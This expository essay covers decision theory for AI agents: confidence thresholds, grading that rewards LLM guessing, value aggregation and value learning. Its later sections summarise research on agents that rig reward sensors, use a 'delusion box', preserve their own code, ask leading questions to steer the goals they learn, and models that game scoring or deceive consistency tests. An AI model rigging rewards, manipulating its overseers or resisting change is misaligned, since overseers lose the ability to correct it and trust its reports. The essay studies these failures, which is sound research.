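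The formal version of the training rule also allows some steering. It requires training to treat futures alike if they share a past and the prior doesn't distinguish them. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and predicting an upward move makes one more likely. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally strongly towards −5. But it could steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

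The predictor may also fail to learn what "true" means. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all its data would be records of what people said, so it might interpret "X is true" as "people would say X". To prevent this, training must always include the truth of X among the possible explanations for someone saying X. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to use that explanation because one fact can account for many separate reports. A popular misconception can also account for many reports, and they present their expectation as an assumption to test.

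A related worry is that the network's answers might leave out some of what it has learned. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that this could happen but that the answers would not contradict what such a system has learned, so people could trust its confident answers. The 2026 paper supports this only for predictors with enough training, and claims only that confident errors would become rare. It also gives no working method for labelling the data. Developers could not build its predictor from an existing language model, so they would have to train one from scratch to test the full design.

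Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that in the short term a predictor without goals could improve the guardrails around an AI agent that nobody fully trusts. The agent would still have its own goals and might look for plans whose risks the predictor underestimates. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns only harm that originates in the predictor.

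## How sure an agent must be before it asserts something

The Scientist AI would estimate a probability, and a separate program would determine whether to release it. Most scientists and language models make plain statements, such as "this drug is safe", so they need a threshold for how high their credence must be before they assert something. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can set that threshold without practical values.

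### The argument from inductive risk

Evidence rarely settles a scientific hypothesis for certain, so a scientist may accept a false hypothesis or turn down a true one while holding out for more evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how sure a scientist needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin takes stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Since accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, Rudner concluded that making value judgments is too. This is known as the argument from inductive risk.

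Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. One hypothesis usually bears on many decisions, and the seriousness of a mistake differs between them. Announcing "there is no fault" after the pump's alarm would serve an owner badly if missing a fault would be very serious, but a credence of 0.155 is useful to any owner.

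Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis, in this case that the probability is 0.155. Taken literally, this goes too far, because the pump agent can have a credence of 0.155 without accepting any claim about its credence. But people have to interpret their data before they can calculate a probability. Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, gives the example of pathologists who examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Similarly, if engineers left borderline cases out of the pump's records and put its false alarm rate at 5% instead of 10%, the posterior after an alarm would be 0.27 instead of 0.155. They could report both figures, which is in the spirit of Jeffrey's reply, but they can't do this for every choice.

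Isaac Levi objected instead that Rudner confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. Levi thought only the second depends on practical consequences. For the first, he proposed epistemic utilities, which are higher for accepting hypotheses that are true and informative. In one version, accepting h has a utility of 1 − q × m(h) if h is true and −q × m(h) if it is false, so its expected utility is P(h) − q × m(h). Vague hypotheses have a high m(h), and q measures how bold the inquirer is.

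Suppose a pump has broken down, and the probability that the cause is the bearing is 0.70, that it is the seal 0.25, and that it is the motor 0.05. Let m(h) be the share of these three causes that h does not rule out.

| Hypothesis accepted | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bearing failed | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| The bearing or the seal failed | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| One of the three failed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

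The boldest inquirer accepts that the bearing failed, and the most cautious accepts only what was already certain. The cost of replacing the wrong part doesn't affect what either accepts. But an engineer deciding whether to order a new seal as well would still need the probabilities, because there is a 30% chance that the bearing is not to blame. Levi shows that acceptance can have a purely epistemic goal, but that doesn't justify ignoring the consequences of a mistake when an audience will act on an assertion.

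Douglas distinguishes two roles for values: a direct role, in which a value is itself a reason to accept a claim, and an indirect role, in which it helps determine how much evidence is enough. Douglas allows values a direct role in choosing what to study but only an indirect role in judging the evidence, which rules out believing a claim because one wants it to be true.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's decisions whether its values have distorted its probabilities or only set how sure it must be before it asserts something. Suppose one inspector certifies a pump only if the odds that it is sound are more than 20 to 1. A second inspector, who has a grudge against the manufacturer, multiplies the odds of a fault by 20 and certifies the pump if the result still favours its being sound. If they start from the same odds, they certify the same pumps. As with the classifier trained on thinned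 data, the difference appears only when someone asks for a probability.

### Whether stakes affect what an agent knows

Practical stakes may also affect whether someone knows something. Keith DeRose introduced the best-known examples in 1992, and Jason Stanley later adapted them. Hannah is driving home on a Friday with a cheque to deposit, and the queue at the bank is long. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing depends on when she deposits the cheque, it seems natural to say she knows that the bank will be open tomorrow. If she has a large bill due and almost no money in her account, it seems more natural to say she doesn't know and ought to check, even though her evidence is the same.

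The view that stakes can make this difference is called pragmatic encroachment. Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, contrasts it with the orthodox view, purism, on which evidence, justified belief and knowledge don't depend on what anyone cares about. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue for encroachment from a link between knowledge and action. If Hannah knows that the bank will be open, she may treat this as a reason to drive home. But she shouldn't treat it as one when the bill is due, so she doesn't know it then, although she would with less at stake.

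Expected utility theory explains what Hannah should do without appealing to what she knows. Suppose her credence that the bank will be open is 0.95, and queueing now would lose her 1 unit of utility. If finding the bank closed would lose her 5, driving home has an expected loss of 0.25, so she should go home. If it would lose her 100, the expected loss is 5, so she should queue. The larger loss raises the credence she needs before driving home from 0.80 to 0.99, but her actual credence is still 0.95.

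A purist can therefore hold that stakes change only what Hannah should do or say. McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines a version of this reply in which Hannah still knows that the bank will be open, but the risk defeats this as a reason for driving home. Purists also point out that encroachment has an odd consequence. If someone cancelled the bill, Hannah could come to know that the bank will be open without learning anything about the bank. Some experiments have found that stakes hardly affect ordinary people's judgments about whether someone knows something. This weakens the appeal to intuition, although philosophers disagree about how to interpret the results.

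Even if higher stakes can take away Hannah's knowledge, her credence stays at 0.95, so an agent that stores credences can choose well without settling the dispute over encroachment. The dispute matters more for an agent that can't track a probability for everything and treats some propositions as settled. If it has recorded only "the bank is open on Saturdays" and a large bill arrives, it can't tell whether it should check. Such an agent needs some way to reopen a question when the stakes rise.

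### Why plain grading rewards guessing

A language model faces Hannah's problem whenever it can either answer a question or say it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state plausible falsehoods partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

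They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and an error earns −t/(1 − t). If the model's confidence in its answer is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is above t, so t is the decision threshold for answering. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, and a model with a confidence of 0.6 expects −0.6 from answering. Under plain grading it expects +0.6. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

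Testing a model at many thresholds amounts to asking for its confidence. Take an equivalent version of the scheme in which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0. Suppose an examiner picks t at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever t is below a cutoff p. Its average score is 1 − (1 − p)²/2 if its answer is right and 1/2 − p²/2 if it is wrong. This is the Brier rule apart from the scale and a bonus for being right that doesn't depend on p, so the model maximizes its expected score by setting p to its true confidence.

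The choice of scoring can reverse a comparison between models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. Plain accuracy favours o4-mini, but with a penalty of 1 for each error, o4-mini scores −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

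### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Stating the penalty helps only if models act on it. In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a February 2026 test in which they gave four leading models thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Telling them about a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at 0.75 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were correct.

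Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to penalties. They told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, on questions from mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident, and one that is right 90% of the time and never abstains averages −9.1 points per question. The type of question may explain part of the difference from the SimpleQA results, since models may be better at recognizing that they don't know an obscure fact than at spotting a mistake in their own reasoning.

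A model can abstain more often without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. On up to 40% of questions, one version made a pattern of decisions that no fixed belief could justify, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

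These models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own confidence, so Moon also gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where strict rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. A gradual response centred on the right threshold can also score well below 1, but Moon's example of one scores 0.22, well above the models' average. The models mostly failed to compare the probability with the threshold, even though they were given both. The SimpleQA results suggest that larger models may do better at this.

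Training with penalties has a stronger effect than stating them. Mohamadi and colleagues rewarded models with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. They trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems with different values of λ. The average scores below follow from their reported results.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
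|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each version of the model does best when it is scored with the same penalty for wrong answers that it was trained with. On logic puzzles, training a smaller model with a penalty of 1 cut its errors from about 15% to below 2%. That model abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles but only 10% of easy ones. When trained with a penalty of 20, it learned to abstain every time.

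A version trained with a fixed penalty has a fixed confidence threshold for answering. When it says "I don't know", a user can't tell whether its confidence was 0.2 or 0.85, so a user with less at stake can't recover an answer that would have been good enough. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and did not match the versions trained with fixed penalties.

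The separation principle suggests getting a probability from the model and applying the threshold outside it, where it is easy to change. Moon did this by asking each model whether its own answer was correct, then adjusting the probabilities with questions whose answers were known. At a threshold of 0.5, this scored better than adding the line about abstaining. But an external threshold can't correct a bad probability. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the added line at a threshold of 0.75. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that their trained models scored higher than a model that reported its confidence, whenever errors were penalized.

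### Who should set the threshold

Developers often have to choose a threshold without knowing what a user has at stake. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift, and that users rarely say how confident they need a model to be. In 2025, they called it impractical to match penalties to real harms, which depend on the question, the application and the users, but argued that stating a threshold makes a test fair even if the number is arbitrary. This is a good argument for using an arbitrary threshold in a test, but such a threshold may be harmful in real use.

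Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, and that a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. A quiz player loses a third of a point from an error, so the model should answer the player only if its confidence is above 0.25. A pharmacist loses 9 points, so the threshold is 0.9. On average, answering is worth 0.73 points to the player and −1 to the pharmacist. If the model must treat an even mix of such users alike and counts their points equally, it should abstain, because answering is worth −0.13 points on average. The right threshold for this mix is 0.82, which comes from the average penalty of 4.67. Averaging the two thresholds would give 0.575, and the model would wrongly answer.

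If the model reports a probability of 0.8 with its answer, the player can use the answer and the pharmacist can look it up elsewhere. The player gains 0.73 and the pharmacist loses nothing. By Jeffrey's argument, no single threshold can do better than this if the probabilities are accurate and users apply their own thresholds correctly.

Kalai and colleagues note that some people disregard a model's warnings of low confidence, and that it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer from them. Stated probabilities are also awkward in long replies. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of containing no mistakes. A single probability for the whole text would hide which claims need checking, and one after every claim would make the text hard to read. The model could instead leave out the doubtful claims, but then it has to choose how probable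 a claim must be to include it.

A system that acts on its own also has to choose, since it has nobody to give the probability to. So does a system whose mistakes would harm someone other than the user. For example, a landlord who asks whether an old boiler is safe has less to lose from a wrong answer than the tenants do. If the system said only that the boiler was 90% likely to be safe, a landlord considering only their own losses might reasonably leave it running. The system should give the probability and also say that the boiler needs an inspection.

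## Agents with several values, or unsure which values are right

The landlord with the old boiler has at least two things to care about, the tenants' safety and the cost of the work. Expected utility theory takes a single utility for each outcome as given, so an agent with several values has to combine them first. The simplest way is a weighted sum, which multiplies the score on each value by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the landlord scores three options from 0 to 10:

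| Option | Safety | Savings | Total if safety has weight 0.7 | Total if safety has weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the boiler | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Repair it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it running | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Repairing the boiler never gets the highest weighted score, whatever the weights. If safety has weight w and savings 1 − w, replacing it scores 10w and leaving it running scores 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. A landlord who prefers a tolerable result on both values to a zero on either can't express this preference as a weighted sum of these scores, but can express it by ranking the options by their lower score.

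Lexical priority ranks options by the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. Exact ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain. If one new boiler has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of leaking gas and another has a 1-in-1,000,001 chance, a landlord who gives safety lexical priority must buy the second, even if it costs £10,000 more. Such preferences can reverse abruptly when a probability changes slightly, which breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so no utility function represents them.

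A constraint rules out every option whose risk is above some limit, such as 1 in 10,000, and lets the landlord choose the cheapest of the rest. This avoids paying a lot for a tiny gain in safety. But it excludes a boiler with a risk of 1 in 9,999 however cheap it is, and gives the landlord no way to choose if every boiler is over the limit. Small permitted risks also add up. A landlord with 100 boilers, each just within the limit, has about a 1-in-100 chance of at least one leak.

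### Building preferences from rules

Some researchers use logic to derive an agent's preferences from its values, without scores. Lorini (2021), in *A Logic of Evaluation*, treats a value as a condition the agent wants to be true. One situation is at least as good as another if it satisfies every value that the other does.

In Lorini's example, an obstacle blocks two robots from their battery charger. Each robot values having a charged battery and not exploiting the other. Leaving the other to clear the obstacle alone counts as exploitation. Helping to clear it can satisfy both values, so helping is each robot's only rational choice.

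Suppose a robot with a broken arm values having a charged battery and not exploiting its partner. If the partner clears the obstacle, the robot's battery is charged but it has exploited its partner. If nobody clears it, the robot has exploited no one but its battery is flat. Neither outcome satisfies every value that the other does, so the logic does not rank them. This differs from indifference, because a small improvement to one outcome would break a tie. If the robot also valued a clear floor, the first outcome would satisfy two values and the second only one, but the logic still would not rank them. Lorini suggests counting values instead, which would favour the first outcome but assumes that all values matter equally. Under the original rule, adding a value can remove a judgment that one situation is at least as good as another but can never create one, so an agent with many values may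 be unable to rank most of its options.

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) describes an agent that settles such conflicts by priority. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the agent has a set of rules for each. A rule has the form "if a, then b, unless b contradicts something already accepted". The agent starts by accepting its observations. It then applies the highest-priority rule that is applicable, accepts its conclusion, and repeats these steps until no more rules apply.

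The order of priority determines an agent's type. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, count 24 possible orders, six of which put beliefs first. They call these six types realistic. A realistic agent is social if its obligations override its desires and selfish if its desires override its obligations.

Suppose the pump agent has a belief rule, "if the alarm sounds, the pump is faulty", and a desire rule, "the pump is sound". When the alarm sounds, a realistic agent applies the belief rule first and accepts that the pump is faulty, which blocks the desire rule. If the agent instead applies the desire rule first, it accepts that the pump is sound, which blocks the belief rule. This is a wishful belief, and the agent forms it without using probabilities.

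Putting beliefs first does not always prevent this. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) discusses an agent that wants decaffeinated coffee and has the belief rule "if I have decaf, decaf is available". The agent has no other information about the coffee, so at first no belief rule applies, and it uses its desire rule to accept "I have decaf". The belief rule now applies, and the agent concludes that decaf is available because it wants some. The mistake is possible because the agent keeps its goals and beliefs in one set. Pandžić and his co-authors fix it by reversing the rule to "in order to have decaf, it must be available". The agent then checks whether decaf is available before it adopts the goal.

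The three also object that the original architecture doesn't record the reasons for its priorities. Suppose an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch passes a drowning child. The original architecture can give helping the child a higher priority. Their version adds rules that link each action to its purpose, so that the agent compares saving a life with keeping a promise.

When an agent ranks whole classes of rules, the higher class wins however little is at stake, as in any lexical ranking. A social agent, for example, would give up the holiday of a lifetime to keep a trivial promise. Dastani and van der Torre allow priorities between individual rules, which helps, but someone then has to rank every pair of rules that might conflict.

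### Credence in rival value systems

An agent may also be unsure which values are right. One response is to treat this like any other uncertainty, giving each value system a credence and each act the average of its scores:

EC(act) = Σ credence in system × score of the act under that system

Philosophers call an act's score its choiceworthiness. An agent maximizes expected choiceworthiness by picking the act with the highest average score, weighted by its credence in each value system. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in system A, which scores an act at +1, and 0.3 in system B, which scores it at −5. Both score abstaining at 0. The act's expected choiceworthiness is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8, so the agent should abstain.

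The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so dividing all of B's scores by ten doesn't change how B ranks acts or gambles. But the expected choiceworthiness is now 0.7 − 0.15 = +0.55, and the agent should act. The change has the same effect on the agent's choices as lowering its credence in B from 0.30 to 0.04.

The calculation therefore needs an exchange rate between A's unit and B's, and neither system provides one. The decision changes when one of B's units is worth about 0.47 of A's (0.7/1.5). Someone who can't name an exact rate may still be confident that it is above or below 0.47.

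One answer is normalization, which rescales each system so that, for example, its best and worst available options are always one unit apart. In this case A's scores stay the same and B's are divided by five, so the act is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. But suppose a third option becomes available that scores −9 under A and −5 under B. It stretches A's range to 10, so A's preference for acting shrinks to 0.1, the act is worth 0.07 − 0.3 = −0.23, and the agent should abstain. The new option has reversed the choice between the other two, even though neither system ranks it above either of them. Normalization also assumes that every system has equally much at stake, when the decision might be trivial under one and momentous under another.

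Voting avoids comparing units. If each system gets votes in proportion to the agent's credence in it, A wins by 0.7 to 0.3 and the agent acts. The agent would still act if B scored the act at −5,000, because votes do not reflect how much is at stake.

Bargaining can take stakes into account when there are several decisions. For example, each system could have a delegate, and the agent could face a second decision in which A scores acting at +5 and B scores it at −1. If the delegates can't agree, a lottery gives control of both decisions to A's delegate with probability 0.7 and to B's otherwise. A's delegate expects 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 from the lottery, and B's expects −4.2. Both do better by agreeing to abstain in the first decision and act in the second, which gives A's delegate 5 and B's −1. Each delegate compares only their own system's scores, so they need no exchange rate between the systems.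 But the deal depends on what happens if they disagree. If the agent would then abstain in both decisions, B's delegate would get 0 without a deal and would refuse this one.

The agent could also follow whichever system it thinks is most likely to be right. This rule is simple, but it ignores the other 30% of the agent's credence no matter how high the stakes are, and its result depends on how one counts systems. If A comes in three versions with credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, B becomes the most likely single system at 0.30 and the agent abstains, even though 70% of its credence still favours acting.

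Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, raise a more basic objection to work such as William MacAskill's on choiceworthiness. A credence over value systems assumes there is a right answer that the agent doesn't yet know, but they argue that in many cases no settled standard exists to be learned. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning comparable in importance although neither is better and they are not equal. No utility function can represent parity, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Dobbe and his co-authors want developers to settle such questions with the people a system affects, and to give those people a way to dissent. This is a good way to choose an exchange rate between values, but a system that has to act before the discussion ends still needs a rule.

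### Learning values from evidence

If there is a right answer, learning it can raise an agent's expected value considerably. An agent that could learn whether A or B was right would act only if A was right, for an expected value of 0.7 on the original scale. Without that information, its best option is to abstain, which has an expected value of 0.

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that designers build agents to do this. A value learner has credences over possible utility functions and updates them as it observes the world. It chooses the action with the highest value of

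Σ P(s, e | action) × Σ P(u | s, e) × u(s)

where s is the resulting state, e the evidence the agent will have by then, and u a possible utility function. Unlike an agent that maximizes a reward signal, it cares about the state of the world, and unlike an ordinary expected utility maximizer, it doesn't need a designer to write down the utility function in advance.

In *value reinforcement learning*, an agent learns which values are right from rewards given by a human judge. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter show that this goes wrong if nothing limits the agent's actions. Suppose a chess program has a credence of 2/3 that losing is bad (utility −1) and 1/3 that losing is good (utility +1), while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. Losing on purpose has an expected utility of −1/3, so the program should avoid it. But suppose the program can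 also rig its reward sensor to read +1. If it loses with the sensor rigged and takes the reading at face value, it will become certain that losing is good. It can foresee this, so it values losing and rigging the sensor at +1.

Everitt and Hutter allow an action only if the rewards the agent expects to see match those it should expect given its credences about utility. The program assigns probability 1/3 to a reward of +1 for losing, but with a rigged sensor it would expect that reward for certain, so the rule forbids rigging the sensor. They prove that for every permitted action, the agent's average credence in each utility function after seeing the reward equals its credence beforehand. The agent can still learn from the rewards it sees, but it can't choose an action because it expects the result to shift its credences in a particular direction.

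In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with a rigged sensor. The restricted agent formed accurate credences about utility from two states known to have unrigged sensors, and under most settings the rule let it choose only states with unrigged sensors. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, not one that acts and learns repeatedly.

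Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, developed a method for agents whose priorities shift with circumstances. Their agent has several objectives and maintains a probability distribution over the weights on them, which it updates from recent experience. In one test, the agent queued for food and could wait its turn or push in, so it had to balance energy against morality. It got the food in 40% of trials, compared with 25% for the best rival method. In another, it crossed a maze in which hazards, deadlines and energy costs changed without warning. It reached the end in 59% of trials, compared with about 1% for the best rival method.

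These are large improvements in performance, but the agent does not learn what anyone values. It treats weights as more probable the higher its own returns look under them, using the likelihood

P(experience | weights) ∝ exp(β × weighted sum of returns)

Suppose the queuing agent expects a return of 8 for energy and 2 for morality. Weights of 0.2 on energy and 0.8 on morality give a total of 3.2, while weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 6.2. If β is 1 and both sets of weights were equally probable beforehand, the second set now has a probability of 95%. The agent has become confident that energy matters more because it expects a higher return for energy.

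Cao and colleagues recognize that maximizing this total could lead to "gaming", and add terms to stabilize the weights. One term discourages the agent from caring about objectives it can't currently achieve. They illustrate the method with a person whose weight on morality falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as time runs out and who then rationalizes jumping the queue. Success in this test means getting the food, so an agent that cares less about morality when hungry will score well.

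### Asking a leading question

An agent that learns its goal from people can also influence what they tell it. Suppose asking honestly would leave two utility functions equally likely, and the agent could score 10 under the first but only 1 under the second. It would expect a score of 5.5 from asking honestly, but 10 from asking a leading question that secures an answer in favor of the first function.

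Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give two conditions that would rule this out. A learning process is unriggable if the reward function the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same whatever it does. It is uninfluenceable if some fact about the environment determines the right reward function and the agent only gathers evidence about that fact:

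P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The leading question fails both conditions because it raises the agent's credence in the first function from 1/2 to certainty, whatever the world is like.

Their main example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child's choice of parent doesn't affect, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother subtracts 1 from the reward whichever career is right, the child still asks her and gets 9, although asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career.

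An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

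One can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal by what the agent would have learned if it had behaved in some fixed way. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that message about what people would have written.

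They tested this on a small grid, where the agent could collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) and lost 0.1 with each move. The father was closer than the mother. An ordinary agent valued each career at half its usual worth until it heard its first answer, which it then adopted. A counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The table shows both agents' scores according to the mother's answer.

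| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent expects | Ordinary agent gets | Counterfactual agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain to say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother certain to say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Certain to agree, equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, either parent would have told the ordinary agent to become a doctor, so it avoided asking and went straight for the money. In the second, it walked over to hear an answer it could already predict. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer.

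The counterfactual agent did well because the designers had already decided that the mother was right. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking. This is a serious drawback because people usually have an agent learn its goals from them so that they can later correct the mistakes they expect to make.

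### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would use a delusion box, which lets an agent replace everything it observes. A reward maximizer would use it. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations would also use it if the box can produce them sooner than real work can. Ring and Orseau halve the value of reaching the goal for each step it takes. If the box can show success in 3 steps and the real task takes 10, the agent will use the box once its credence that the box exists exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128.

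An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly would use the box to show itself something monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge, by trying to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, would generally leave the box alone, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself. But such an agent would not care about keeping a pump running, and might break it to see what happens.

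Ring and Orseau then suppose that the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. A reward maximizer with a delusion box can give itself full reward for as long as its program survives. They argue that it will behave just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

An agent that calculates utility from its model of the world, like the one that cared about the pump and not the alarm, has no reason to use the delusion box if its model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the model must be accurate, but points out that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

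### When the world model changes

An agent whose utility function is defined in terms of its model of the world has a problem when it finds a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, where its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case its utility function no longer applies to anything.

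De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then using the old utilities. A second translation goes from the old model to the new. A search program finds both translations by trying to make each model, once translated, predict the same movements and observations as the other, using KL divergence to measure the error.

In the test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation the program found matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the middle position about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other position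 has 0, as one would hope. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, it would now aim for the new fourth, and the middle position would have a utility of about 0.5.

The corridor is an easy case, because the agent can see when it is at an end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Predictions may also not settle which utilities to use. Suppose the pump agent's utility function assigns a loss of 20 to running a faulty pump, but the agent learns that pumps are never simply faulty or sound, and that their bearings wear gradually from 0 to 100%. With more data, it could learn how quickly bearings wear and when they are likely to seize, but the owner would have to say how bad it is to run a pump that is 60% worn.

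## Whether language models keep beliefs and utilities apart

An engineer can read the pump agent's credence and losses from its memory. Researchers have no agreed way to do this with a language model, so they usually ask it for a probability. The number it states, called an elicited belief, may have little to do with what the model does next.

Experiments from 2026 address three questions: whether the probabilities models state explain their choices, whether models apply the costs users give them, and whether stakes or goals change what models believe. A model could do well on one and badly on another, such as by correctly applying every cost to a belief that the costs had already distorted.

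### Whether stated probabilities explain choices

Many pairs of beliefs and utilities fit the same choices, so choices alone don't show what a model believes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same case in another, so that neither answer could influence the other. They then applied two tests that don't require knowing the model's utilities.

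The first test is whether the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model's decision reveals. Suppose a model reads 1,000 reports on pumps and states a probability of 0.155 for each, and 155 of the pumps turn out to be faulty. It shuts down 500 pumps, of which 125 are faulty, and leaves the other 500 running, of which 30 are faulty. Someone who saw only the stated probabilities would expect the same risk in both groups, but the actual rates are 25% and 6%. The model must have responded to something in the reports that its stated probability left out.

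The second test is whether the stated probability guides the decision. If a model can only shut the pump down or keep it running, it should never become less likely to shut the pump down as its stated probability of a fault rises. If it has more than two options, its choices should shift steadily, as that probability rises, towards those that are relatively better if there is a fault.

Both tests follow from treating the model as a nearly rational agent, which chooses the probability q(a) of each action to maximize

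Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

The penalty C can represent random errors or a reluctance to depart from default behaviour. If C is the KL divergence from a default policy, the trade-off is the one that leads to exponential tilting. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model's choices pass both tests if and only if an agent of this general kind could have made them while believing the stated probabilities. Passing both tests doesn't prove that the model has those beliefs. A model that stated random numbers and acted at random would pass the first test, and a model skilled at deception could pass both.

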